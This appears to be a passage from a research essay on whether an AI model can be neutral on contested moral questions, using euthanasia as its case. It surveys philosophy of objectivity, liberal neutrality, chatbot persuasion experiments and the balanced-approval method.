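OpenAI's rule that a model should take an objective point of view assumes that one exists on a question such as euthanasia. Philosophers disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by objectivity and neutrality. The best-known name for such a standpoint comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's book *The View from Nowhere* (1986).

### Stepping back from one's own view

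Nagel describes objectivity as a method of understanding in his earlier lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979). He explains that we become more objective about something by stepping back from our view of it and forming a new view, which treats the old one as part of what needs explaining. Physics developed in this way. People noticed that objects have properties that cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies, and that these properties also affect other objects when nobody is looking. They then tried to describe those properties without mentioning how they look, feel or sound to anyone. Creatures with quite different senses could in principle share the resulting physics.

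We can keep stepping back from our own viewpoint, so objectivity is a matter of degree. According to a review of Nagel's earlier work in The New York Review of Books, we detach ourselves first from our personal situation, then from our time, class and society, and finally from our species. Nagel didn't think anyone could complete the process. What an experience is like for the person having it is part of reality, and a description from no standpoint leaves it out.

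In ethics, stepping back produces a new set of values. Someone with a headache has a reason to take aspirin, and other people can recognise it as a reason. When we look at our own reasons from outside, we may keep some, reject others as mere appearances and add new ones. Nagel's only method for this is to propose principles and judge which is most plausible given everything else we are confident of. But this method can lead to definite verdicts. Nagel thinks someone who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch a finger is objectively wrong, even if the preference involves no contradiction.

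Nagel's objective standpoint therefore includes opinions. A model that set out the considerations on euthanasia but declined to judge between them would have stopped partway through the process. If it did give a verdict, having no personal stake in the matter wouldn't be enough to make that verdict objective, since Nagel also warns against turning "personal tastes and prejudices into cosmic values".

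An objective view of ethics is incomplete because some reasons depend on who is acting. A patient's suffering gives anyone a reason to want it to end, which Nagel calls an agent-neutral reason. A doctor's reason not to kill a patient is agent-relative, because it concerns what this doctor does and not only how many people die. Sedivy (2009) explains in *Nagel* that Nagel rejects theories that judge acts only by their outcomes because they leave out agent-relative reasons. The two reasons can conflict in euthanasia, and the doctor's reason remains even from a more detached point of view.

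Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, popularized a different use of "view from nowhere", as a criticism of reporters who claim authority by seeming to have no position. A reporter who writes that critics call a bill dangerous and supporters deny it, without checking who is right, hasn't stepped back in Nagel's sense and may hold the same assumptions as before. Some chatbot answers fit Rosen's description well. In Röttger and colleagues' quiz experiment, some replies stressed that the model could not express an opinion but still argued for one side.

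### Knowledge from somewhere in particular

In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988), a feminist theorist of science, calls the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick". An insect's eye and a satellite's camera each detect certain things and process them in a particular way, so even a photograph is not a neutral record. Haraway argues that all knowledge similarly comes from a particular standpoint. People who claim to have no standpoint usually belong to a dominant group that regards its own position as normal, and the claim makes it harder to hold them to account.

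Web authors, raters and the writers of company rules all shape a language model's answer on euthanasia. The answer can still look as though it comes from nobody, because the model has no body, religion or dying parent. Their influence is easy to see in talkie, the model trained only on text from before 1931, because its answers on moral questions sound dated. A current model's text also stops at a certain date and overrepresents certain languages and publishers, but its users are less likely to notice because they have absorbed many of the same assumptions.

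Haraway rejects relativism as well, describing it as "being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". A reviewer of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books raises a related worry that giving up on objectivity allows every propagandist his distortions. Haraway thinks some standpoints are better than others and tends to prefer those of people with little power, who are less likely to mistake their own position for a universal one, though their views still need critical examination. This preference doesn't settle the euthanasia debate, because a dying patient who wants euthanasia and a disabled patient who fears being pressured into it may both have little power.

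One reply to Haraway is that some standpoints are less partial than others. A judge has a background and political opinions, but can still step aside from a relative's case, hear both sides and give reasons that others can check. Haraway could accept much of this, since she wants "better accounts of the world" and denies only that they come from nowhere. Nagel agrees that no view is complete. They differ mainly on how to improve one. Nagel wants us to move away from our own perspective, while Haraway wants us to take responsibility for it and connect it with other people's. A developer could do some of both by disclosing whose text and ratings shaped a model and checking its answers against objections from people outside those groups.

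### Neutral aims, reasons and effects

Political philosophers have asked a narrower question, whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, sets out three senses of neutrality from a debate that includes John Rawls, Charles Larmore and Joseph Raz. These senses also apply to a chatbot if we replace the state with the chatbot's developer and the state's policies with the chatbot's answers.

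Suppose someone asks an assistant whether euthanasia should be legal. Without giving a verdict, the assistant describes the law in several countries and the strongest arguments on each side, including patients' choice, the relief of suffering, the sanctity of life and the risk of pressure on vulnerable people.

| Sense | A state violates it when | The answer on euthanasia |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality of aim | It adopts a policy in order to make one idea of the good life more or less successful | Passes if the developer wanted to inform users and not to win them over |
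| Neutrality of justification | Its fundamental reason for a policy is a judgment about the value of one such idea | Passes if the reason is that users should decide for themselves |
| Neutrality of effect | Its policy can be expected to help some ideas more than others, relative to a baseline | Fails if it persuades more people on one side than on the other |

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people read the answer, of whom 500 support legalisation and 500 oppose it. Many of the opponents had never considered the question open to debate, and 50 of them come to support legalisation after seeing it presented as one of several reasonable views. Ten supporters change their minds. Support rises from 500 to 540, although the developer's aim and reason were both neutral.

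The developer could give opponents' arguments more space until equal numbers moved each way, but it would then treat the two sides unequally. Which side the answer helps also depends on what people would have read without it. If the same people would otherwise have read web pages that raised support to 560, the answer has helped the opponents. Rawls thought that even a just state could not be neutral in effect, because its institutions inevitably help some ways of life gain followers. Larmore likewise applied neutrality to how policies are justified, not to their results.

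Passing the first two tests is not enough. Patten gives the example of legislators who establish the majority's religion only because doing so will strengthen the state's authority. They make no judgment about whether the religion is true, but the policy plainly favours it. Patten therefore proposes a further standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires a policy to accommodate rival views equally, whatever its motives or results. A company's assistant would fail this standard if the company had it endorse the majority view on euthanasia just to avoid complaints.

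The comparison with the state has limits. *Political Liberalism*, a review of Rawls's book of that name, says that liberals who disagree about which rights people have may still agree that those rights should not depend on any particular idea of the good life, but they don't ask the state to be neutral about rights themselves. Someone who believes that euthanasia is murder sees it as a violation of rights, and so has no more reason to want neutrality about it than about theft. Companies also lack the state's power to fine or imprison people. Patten bases the state's duty of neutrality on fairness, and says that this duty doesn't apply to private individuals in the same way. A company that answers hundreds of millions of people is probably somewhere between a state and a private individual.

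### Testing the claim that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no AI system can fully achieve it. Some of the paper's premises are about the concept of neutrality, and others are about facts concerning people or current models. Not all of them support a conclusion as strong as "impossible".

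One conceptual argument against a view from nowhere is that being neutral means affirming values such as tolerance and civility, which favours some viewpoints. Another is that there is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position.

Patten has a good answer to the first. Neutrality can be a "downstream" value, one that follows from other values without claiming to be free of them. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral. Patten derives neutrality from the value of giving people a fair opportunity to live by their own ideas of the good. Views that would deny others this opportunity have no claim to neutral treatment, so a developer could consistently stay neutral on euthanasia and condemn slavery. Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification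 may be possible for people who accept the values behind it.

The second premise rules out neutrality only in the sense of taking a middle position. A writer can give arguments for and against euthanasia without advocating a compromise, such as legalising it only for the terminally ill, but still has to choose which arguments to include.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that inaction favours the stronger side. A chatbot's refusal to discuss euthanasia leaves the law as it is, but so does an answer that changes nobody's mind. Whether refusals help the side that is already ahead depends partly on where users go next, which researchers could measure.

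Another premise is that nobody can verify neutrality, because effects are uncertain and intentions are hidden. This limits what we can know about an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer isn't neutral. Researchers could also measure some effects by randomly assigning people to read different answers and comparing their opinions afterwards.

The technical premises are empirical claims that people with political leanings produce the training text and the ratings, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a one-sided answer by chance. The evidence that the data is biased is strong, but biased data doesn't make a neutral model impossible. Training can make a model withhold its verdict almost every time, though the arguments it presents may still be lopsided. Chance matters much less for a model that gives a similar balanced answer every time than for one that argues for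 legalisation half the time and against it the other half. Fisher and colleagues describe neutrality as "currently" impossible on technical grounds and the complete removal of bias as an unsolved research problem, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

Their argument rules out a neutrality that rests on no values or guarantees equal effects on every view, but it doesn't show that a developer can't have neutral aims and reasons on a particular question, or treat the two sides equally. Fisher and colleagues accept that partial neutrality is worth pursuing, and quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

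### Eight approximations and their costs

They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality in a single answer, in a whole system or across all available systems. The table applies each to euthanasia.

| Level | Approximation | What it would mean | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to discuss euthanasia | The user gets no help and may not learn their legal rights |
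| Answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering the question | The reply may confuse the user, and stating the current law may seem to endorse it |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and the answer may be long or create false balance |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model labels a one-sided answer as one-sided | The answer may still do harm despite the label |
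| System | Uniform neutrality | The model answers everyone in the same way | The answer ignores personal circumstances and may itself be one-sided |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model adopts each user's own leaning | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System | System transparency | The developer discloses the model's leanings and their sources | A bias can influence people who know about it |
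| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among assistants with different leanings | Users may get contradictory answers, and some systems may spread misinformation |

Fisher and colleagues rate the approximations of neutrality on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on users' control, but its fairness rating seems generous. An assistant that told every user that euthanasia is murder would satisfy uniform neutrality because it gave everyone the same answer, even though that answer favours one view.

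Uniform and reflective neutrality are incompatible whenever users disagree. GPT's habit of mirroring users on abortion would count as reflective neutrality, although OpenAI's objectivity rule forbids it. The name comes from therapists' practice of repeating a patient's thought to remain neutral. Repeating a thought adds nothing to the patient's case, but an assistant that agrees with a user can supply a page of new arguments, so "neutrality" is a poor description of what it does.

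Fisher and colleagues suggest making AI systems more transparent with a "political nutrition label". It would report a model's leanings on separate dimensions, such as economic and social questions, and describe sources of bias, including the people who rated its answers. Different countries and languages would have their own labels. This would provide some of the accountability that Haraway wants, although someone would have to decide what goes on the label.

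Neutrality through diversity doesn't yet exist, because most models in the cited studies lean liberal. The formal definition of this neutrality requires the variance among systems' answers to exceed a threshold. That condition could hold even if few people encountered a dissenting view. For example, four assistants that favour legalising euthanasia might together have 98% of users, and a fifth that opposes it might have the other 2%.

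Fisher and colleagues also tested which approximations models were already using. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in 20.8%. The researchers then wrote 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that they wanted models to answer directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of the questions and avoided answering another 16.7%. This is excessive caution only if the rights in the declaration are settled, as the researchers judged them to be. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and human reviewers who checked a small sample agreed with it only 75% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

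### What averaging many views produces

Perhaps a developer could reach a neutral standpoint by combining many people's opinions, so that individual quirks cancel out. There is a sound statistical idea behind this. Suppose that there is a correct answer to how wrong euthanasia is, and that each person's judgment misses it by a random error with variance σ². If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error among n people is:

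σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If people's errors are independent, the correlation ρ is zero, and averaging 1,000 people reduces the variance to a thousandth of σ², the variance for one person. If ρ is 0.2, the variance never falls below a fifth of σ², however many people are averaged. Five people with independent errors would do as well. People who share a religion or read the same news are likely to make similar mistakes, so adding a million more of them would barely help.

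The calculation also assumes that there is a correct answer. Nagel believes that some moral questions have one, but many people would deny that the question of euthanasia does. If they are right, an average only summarizes opinion, and it depends on which people are included and how they are weighted, so it is not a view from nowhere. By Pew's figures, the share of adults in Sweden and Nigeria who call abortion morally unacceptable averages 45.5% if the two countries count equally and about 80% if every adult counts equally.

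Polling every adult alive would avoid having to choose which countries to include. It would still leave out the last steps in Nagel's sequence, because all the answers would come from one period and one species. A worldwide poll in 1930 would probably have given a different result on interracial marriage than one today, and a poll on eating meat can't include animals.

Averaging also differs from Nagel's method of stepping back, which lets us reject a view after examining where it came from. An average gives an opinion based on a misunderstanding of euthanasia law the same weight as an informed objection. Haraway objects to wholes made by "summing and subsuming parts", and Fisher and colleagues warn of majority bias when developers combine users' preferences. An average of many people's opinions is still less partial than the opinion of one rater or a small committee, so averaging is a reasonable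 way to reduce the influence of a few individuals, as long as nobody mistakes the result for an objective answer.

In later work that Sedivy discusses, Nagel describes another way to take many people into account. In this kind of moral reasoning, derived from Kant, a person tries to see a matter from every individual's point of view at once and find motives they could all share. Christine Korsgaard, responding to Nagel, argues that values are "intersubjective", rather than subjective or objective, and depend on the structure of personal relations. If either is right, an answer on euthanasia should rest on reasons that the patient, the doctor and the family could each accept, and a 60% majority doesn't give the other 40% such a reason.

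A model could attempt this kind of reasoning, but it might not find an answer that everyone can accept. Nagel suspected that no general principles for weighing personal reasons against impersonal ones are acceptable from all points of view under all realistic conditions. For example, a patient who asks to die and a doctor who refuses to help might understand each other's reasons fully and still disagree.

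## Declining to give an opinion or taking a position

When someone asks an assistant whether euthanasia is wrong, it can give an opinion or decline to. Some people want it to decline because they worry that one company's product could change millions of minds on a question the company has no mandate to decide. Others want it to answer, and point out that the model leans one way even if it declines, and that some moral views are better supported by argument than others. An assistant can also discuss the subject without giving an opinion, and several arguments for declining support only this policy, not a refusal to discuss the subject at all.

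### How far a model can change people's minds

ChatGPT receives about a billion messages a day, according to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, so even a slight moral tendency could affect a whole society if users picked it up. The first experiments on whether users adopt a model's views used models that are now obsolete. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly configured to favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were one-sided. The researchers avoided subjects on which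 people have entrenched views, so the effect might be smaller on abortion.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, got contradictory answers from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They showed each participant one of these answers before asking for a judgment on the trolley problem. Participants tended to side with the answer they saw, and knowing that it came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgment without the advice. The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. These participants had evidently paid attention, so the advice might have less effect on a typical user. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's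 advice had about as much influence as an expert's, though not on every decision.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports later experiments with longer conversations, in which 19 models tried to persuade British adults of assigned positions on 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. Giving a model personal details about the user increased persuasion by less than one point on a 100-point scale. Telling it to supply facts and evidence had a larger effect, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

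*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* also studies writing assistants, but on more divisive subjects, including whether the death penalty should be illegal. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people's opinions moved towards the assistant's even when they accepted none of its suggestions. Warning people that the assistant could make mistakes didn't prevent this.

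Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether users pick up a model's style of moral reasoning. They built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued for whatever does the most good overall. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of them. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a larger benefit, and in the other ten the benefit was too small to justify the harm. Comparing the two sets separates a person's concern for outcomes (U) from their resistance to causing harm (D):

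U = R₁ − R₂

D = R₂ / (1 − U)

R₁ is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the benefit is small, and R₂ is the share they reject when it is large. Someone with an R₁ of 90% and an R₂ of 50% scores 0.4 for concern about outcomes and 0.83 for resistance to harm. In the first of two studies, each chatbot raised the score for the concern it argued for and left the other score roughly unchanged.

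In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people in Hong Kong rate how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was high and for strictness if it was low. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, so some of the change in ratings could have occurred without the chatbot, although the researchers report ruling this out.

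| Task | Participants | Shift towards the model's side |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a post about social media | 1,506 | 0.22 or 0.19 standard deviations, depending on the side |
| Discussing a political issue | 76,977 | 8.6 and 11.8 points out of 100 for two versions of GPT-4o; in an earlier GPT-4o test, 36% to 42% of the shift remained after a month |
| Writing about the death penalty and other issues | 2,582 | Almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 |
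| Discussing 20 dilemmas | 124 | 0.90 and 0.98 standard deviations between the two groups; 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks |
| Discussing wrongdoing | 53 | 1.25 points stricter or 0.50 more lenient on a scale from 1 to 9; 1.48 and 0.67 after two weeks |

In all five experiments, the researchers set the model up to favour one side, so the figures show what a model can do rather than what an assistant normally does. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *DeliberationBench*, in which 4,088 Americans talked to one of six assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, as a discussion partner. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

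The researchers compared these changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens studies balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue before being polled again. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both, which suggests that the assistants' influence was mostly the kind people welcome. But the proposals concerned subjects such as voting systems and energy. Learning how ranked-choice voting works is a good reason to change one's mind about it, but it's less clear what information should change someone's mind about whether euthanasia is wrong.

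Declining can't remove all of a model's influence, and aiming for that would be a mistake. Stray points out that an AI trained to have no effect on people's beliefs would lie to stop them changing their minds. The experiments support a narrower policy of not pushing users towards a verdict, particularly when they haven't asked for one and may not notice the push.

### Taking a model's word for it

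Many philosophers think it is worse to conclude that euthanasia is wrong by adopting a model's answer than by weighing an argument, even if the answer is correct. *Rage against the authority machines* draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, who distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. Understanding helps a person deal with new situations. Someone who has only accepted that euthanasia is wrong can't tell whether the same objection applies to switching off a ventilator. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has asked why it seems strange to defer to someone else on a purely moral question when we defer to experts on facts all the time.

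People seem to defer to models. In Landes, Francis and Everett's *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than models but found both equally persuasive on everyday moral dilemmas. In another of their studies, a model that gave good reasons was no more persuasive than one that gave none, though absurd reasons may have made its advice less persuasive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result and attributes it to the dilemmas themselves, because people facing a hard choice want advice and a chatbot readily supplies it.

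These findings are a much stronger argument against giving verdicts without reasons than against discussing the question. A refusal gives the user no more understanding than a one-word answer does. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that people's moral abilities could atrophy if they let AI decide for them, but also argues that a model improves moral judgment only by exposing users to good reasoning. A model that merely applied each user's existing principles would reinforce the views they already hold.

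Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes that users treat a reliable system's output as evidence to add to their own reasons, not as a replacement for them. This is sensible, but it implies that a model's verdict on euthanasia should count for very little. The verdict's weight as evidence depends on how reliable the model is on the subject, and there is no agreed set of answers to check that against.

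### Whether a company should speak like a university

Nobody has given an assistant's developer a mandate to speak for the public on moral questions. The lack of a mandate is a stronger objection to an assistant giving moral opinions than to a newspaper columnist doing so. Few people think columnists should keep quiet for that reason, but readers can choose a columnist whose views they know. People consult an assistant about everything, including their tax returns and their children's homework, often without knowing which moral views it tends to express.

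Universities have also had to decide whether to take positions on contested questions. The *Report on the University's Role in Political and Social Action* (1967), written by the Kalven Committee of University of Chicago faculty, calls a university "the home and sponsor of critics; it is not itself the critic". According to the Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, the purpose of this neutrality is to give members the fullest freedom to express their own opinions. If the university took a side on a war, professors who disagreed would have to dissent from their employer. By analogy, an assistant's developer should take no side on euthanasia so that users can argue about it freely.

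The analogy is imperfect because a university's neutrality leaves its professors free to give their opinions, so a student can still ask an ethicist what they think of euthanasia. An assistant speaks for the institution and also does the professor's job, so when it declines, the user can't ask a colleague instead. The closest equivalent to the Kalven policy would be an assistant that discusses euthanasia and helps users build and test whatever case they want to make, but gives no verdict of its own.

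The committee allowed exceptions to its rule, which Middle Tennessee State University describes as "a heavy presumption" against collective statements on political and social issues. A university should defend its own mission of free inquiry, and it has to act as an institution when it owns property, accepts money or awards honours. AI developers can't avoid some choices either. For example, a company can't leave it to users to decide whether its assistant will help a patient fill in an application for assisted dying. People may also suspect evasion even when an institution has a neutrality rule. The Chicago Maroon reports that students and faculty have accused University of Chicago administrators of using the university's related free-speech principles to sidestep difficult questions.

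### What remains after a refusal

As Fisher and colleagues argue, declining to answer can favour existing arrangements, but answering can too. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) warns that models may justify the status quo by default and make alternatives seem less plausible, and the chatbots that preferred existing policies are examples. A refusal can do less damage than such a slanted answer because it gives users no new reason to favour the existing law.

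More seriously, a refusal can hide a model's lean without removing it. Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, studied how models respond when users mention what they intend to do, such as campaigning for a candidate. The models often began with praise, such as "That's great to hear!", and sometimes with criticism. An assistant could decline to say whether euthanasia is wrong and then congratulate a user who plans to campaign for its legalisation. Writing assistants can also favour a side without anyone asking for their opinion.

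A model that avoids a question can even influence people's views on other issues. In their second study, Lyu and colleagues had 274 Americans respond to the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or alone, and then asked about 11 policies that the conversations hadn't covered. By making people more resistant to causing harm, the rule-based chatbot reduced support for legalising euthanasia and for abortion rights, and made people less willing to vote for a death penalty policy. The estimate for abortion was more than twice as large as the one for euthanasia, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The chatbot also reduced support for gun restrictions and compulsory organ donation, so people probably became warier of new policies in general. The other chatbot had no significant effect on support for any of the policies through people's moral inclinations.

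An assistant trained to give no opinion on euthanasia could therefore still affect what users think of euthanasia through the way it reasons about other subjects. Krügel and colleagues thought chatbots should decline to take moral stances, but they acknowledged that everyday dilemmas are subtle and that a chatbot may not recognise one. One response is that developers should reduce hidden leanings wherever they find them, and that having the assistant state opinions openly would only add to its influence. That's a fair point, but until developers succeed, telling users that the assistant takes no position may make them less alert to the positions it does take.

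### When taking a position may be justified

If a model already leans towards legalising euthanasia, saying so lets users take that into account. This argument for candour is strongest when the lean is stable. GPT-4o gave both answers to the trolley problem when asked repeatedly, so a single "yes" would misrepresent it. A candid assistant might have to report that it usually supports one side and sometimes the other, which would be more useful to a researcher than to someone looking for advice.

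Candour also gives users no reason to think that the model's view is correct. Defending a position on that ground requires arguing that some answers to disputed questions are better supported than others. The philosophy of education offers a test. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand argues that whether teachers should try to persuade pupils of a moral standard or only explain the arguments depends on how good the arguments are.

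| State of the arguments | Hand's examples | Teacher's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive reasons to accept the standard | Keep your promises; do not cheat | Help pupils understand and accept the justification |
| Inconclusive either way | Do not eat meat; vote in elections | Explain both sides and let pupils form a view |
| Decisive reasons to reject the standard | Do not engage in homosexual acts | Help pupils see the flaws and reject it |

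Hand considers it "tantamount to deception" to present a settled standard as though reasonable people disagreed about it. *Reading Task Controversial Issue* (2026) explains that he doesn't use disagreement as the test because some people deny that the world is round, yet teachers don't treat its shape as an open question. Under his rule, an assistant would tell a user in Nigeria that homosexuality isn't wrong, even though nearly all adults there disagree. A developer who follows the rule doesn't need to choose a population to poll but must judge which arguments are decisive.

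Hand's critics focus on that judgment. *Inquiry without standards* (2020) questions his distinction between controversial and uncontroversial standards, and *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* warns of indoctrination when teachers mistake a controversial standard for a settled one. Gregory, in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the usual methods of steering pupils towards a conclusion interfere with rational persuasion. These objections are more serious for a company than for a teacher, because a company may build its mistake into every conversation, while a teacher's mistake reaches one class, whose parents and other teachers may disagree.

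Euthanasia probably belongs in Hand's inconclusive group, along with eating meat. His rule would then stop an assistant from trying to persuade users, but not necessarily from disclosing a view. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, observes that a teacher who says "I believe that Jesus Christ is the son of God" is disclosing a belief, while one who leaves out "I believe" is asking pupils to accept the claim. An assistant could likewise say that it leans towards permitting euthanasia without saying that euthanasia is permissible. Users probably wouldn't respond differently to the two statements, since people follow moral advice that comes without any argument. Researchers could test this by giving one group the disclosure and another the assertion.

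Hearing a different opinion might also help users reason, because an assistant that disagrees and explains why gives them an argument to answer, which an echo chamber doesn't. However, Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that the influence is one-way. In the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of moral discussion, participants are open to changing their own conduct in response to each other's reasons. Chatbots adapt to what users write, but in Monti's view they don't change their conduct in this way. Even if a chatbot concedes a point about euthanasia to one user, it will give the next user its original opinion.

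### One opinion in millions of conversations

An assistant that takes positions could get them from the leanings it picked up from web text and raters, the company's own views, or the conclusions of philosophers the company trusts. It isn't obvious that any of these should guide the public. Lyu and colleagues warn of covert "moral engineering", in which a system's design shapes what its users believe.

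Mistakes are more dangerous when one model advises many people, even if the model is as reliable as a person. Suppose a million people consult a million different advisers, each with an independent 10% chance of giving seriously bad moral advice. About 100,000 people will get bad advice, but most of their friends will have heard something better. If they all consult one model that also has a 10% chance of being wrong on that question, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that everybody does. The expected number of people who get bad advice is the same, but when the model is wrong, users can't discover the mistake by comparing answers. A rule to refuse carries the same risk, because a million people might all go without help they should have had.

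Opinions could also become more alike. Let x be a person's position on euthanasia and m the model's, and suppose each conversation moves the person a tenth of the way towards the model:

x′ = x + 0.1(m − x)

The gap between any two users then shrinks by a tenth, and after seven such conversations less than half of it remains. Some of the people who changed their views may have had better arguments than the model. Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing-assistant experiments, told Science News that AI can homogenise "our thoughts" as well as our words. Teng and colleagues fear a loss of ideological diversity.

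The formula assumes that each shift lasts and that the model always takes the same side. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than half of GPT-4o's effect had disappeared after a month. Hewitt and colleagues found that the spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which wasn't significantly different from the change in the control group, and that the differences between Democrats and Republicans didn't shrink. So conversations with today's assistants don't necessarily make people agree. An assistant that gave everyone the same verdict might have a different effect, so homogenisation is a better argument against taking positions than against discussing moral questions.

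### A daughter asks about euthanasia

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether euthanasia is wrong. Later in the conversation, she explains that her father has motor neurone disease and lives where assisted dying is legal. He has asked her to support his request for it, and she wants to know whether she should.

An assistant that refuses to discuss euthanasia answers neither question. Refusing the first may do little harm, because she can read about the debate elsewhere. An assistant that withholds only its verdict could explain why people disagree and ask what prompted the question. One that takes positions might say that euthanasia can be permissible when a competent adult with an incurable illness repeatedly asks for it, and that the risk of pressure is the best objection. This gives her a definite claim to examine, but the persuasion experiments suggest that she might adopt it and later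 believe she had always thought so. The case for withholding a verdict is strong here, because nothing urgent depends on the answer and a great many people ask the same question.

Refusing to answer the second question leaves her without help when she most needs it, and the assistant can give most of that help without judging whether euthanasia is wrong. "Support" could mean listening to her father, defending his decision to her brothers or being in the room when he dies, and she might be willing to do only some of these. She could believe that euthanasia is wrong and still want to stay with him. The assistant can ask her what he has said about his reasons, whether he feels like a burden, and what she could live with afterwards. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes this role as that of a facilitator of moral reflection rather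 than an authority that settles the matter.

The assistant shouldn't be neutral about everything. Tillson defends teaching people to believe something when the truth is known and a mistake would be harmful. By that standard, the assistant should say plainly that helping someone die outside the legal procedure can be a serious crime, and that a doctor should check whether treatable pain or depression is behind the request. The assistant shouldn't soften these points for the sake of balance.

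The personal question is harder than the general one for an assistant that takes positions. Even if euthanasia can be permissible, it doesn't follow that she should support her father, because that also depends on her own commitments, including any religious ones, and on facts about him that the assistant has heard only from her. A model confident enough to answer the general question could reasonably decline the personal one. It would then have to avoid implying a verdict through its tone, for example by calling her plan to support him "a loving decision".

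She may still insist on knowing what the assistant thinks. If the developer forbids opinions, the assistant would decline again and might seem evasive to someone in distress. If the developer allows disclosure, the assistant could first help her set out her own reasons, then say which way it leans and why she shouldn't give its view much weight. Naaman similarly writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help with his work. Nobody has shown that this order protects people from deferring to a model, but she would at least have her own reasons in front of her when she read its answer.

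## Presenting several sides

Whether an assistant presents the euthanasia debate fairly depends on which sides it includes and how well it argues for each one. Researchers have recently tested this by asking people on each side what they think of the assistant's answers.

### Hearing opponents and keeping their trust

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes one reason for presenting several sides from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought people should engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". A supporter of euthanasia who has heard only weak objections can't know whether they would still support it after hearing a strong one. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger similarly says that a neutral text should give the best arguments and evidence for each main view.

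Another reason comes from mediation, where neutrality keeps the trust of both parties. Stray and colleagues would rather have some AI models that opposing camps all trust than a separate source for each camp. In an earlier essay, Stray quotes a mediator who prefers "multi-partial", meaning "I favor everyone equally", to "impartial".

These reasons can conflict. A very good argument against euthanasia might shake supporters' confidence, which is what Mill wanted, but also make them trust the assistant less. People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, which researchers call the hostile media effect. Trust may not always require neutrality either, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator with close ties to a conflict can sometimes be effective.

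### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues turn the mediator's aim into a rule. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the average approval that the two sides give to an answer y, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answer with **maximum equal approval** is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, over all answers y on the frontier

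The table shows invented scores for five answers to the question "Should euthanasia be legal?"

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for legalisation | 0.76 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Argues against it | 0.46 | 0.75 | Yes |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.69 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Four different views at length | 0.64 | 0.64 | No |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.40 | No |

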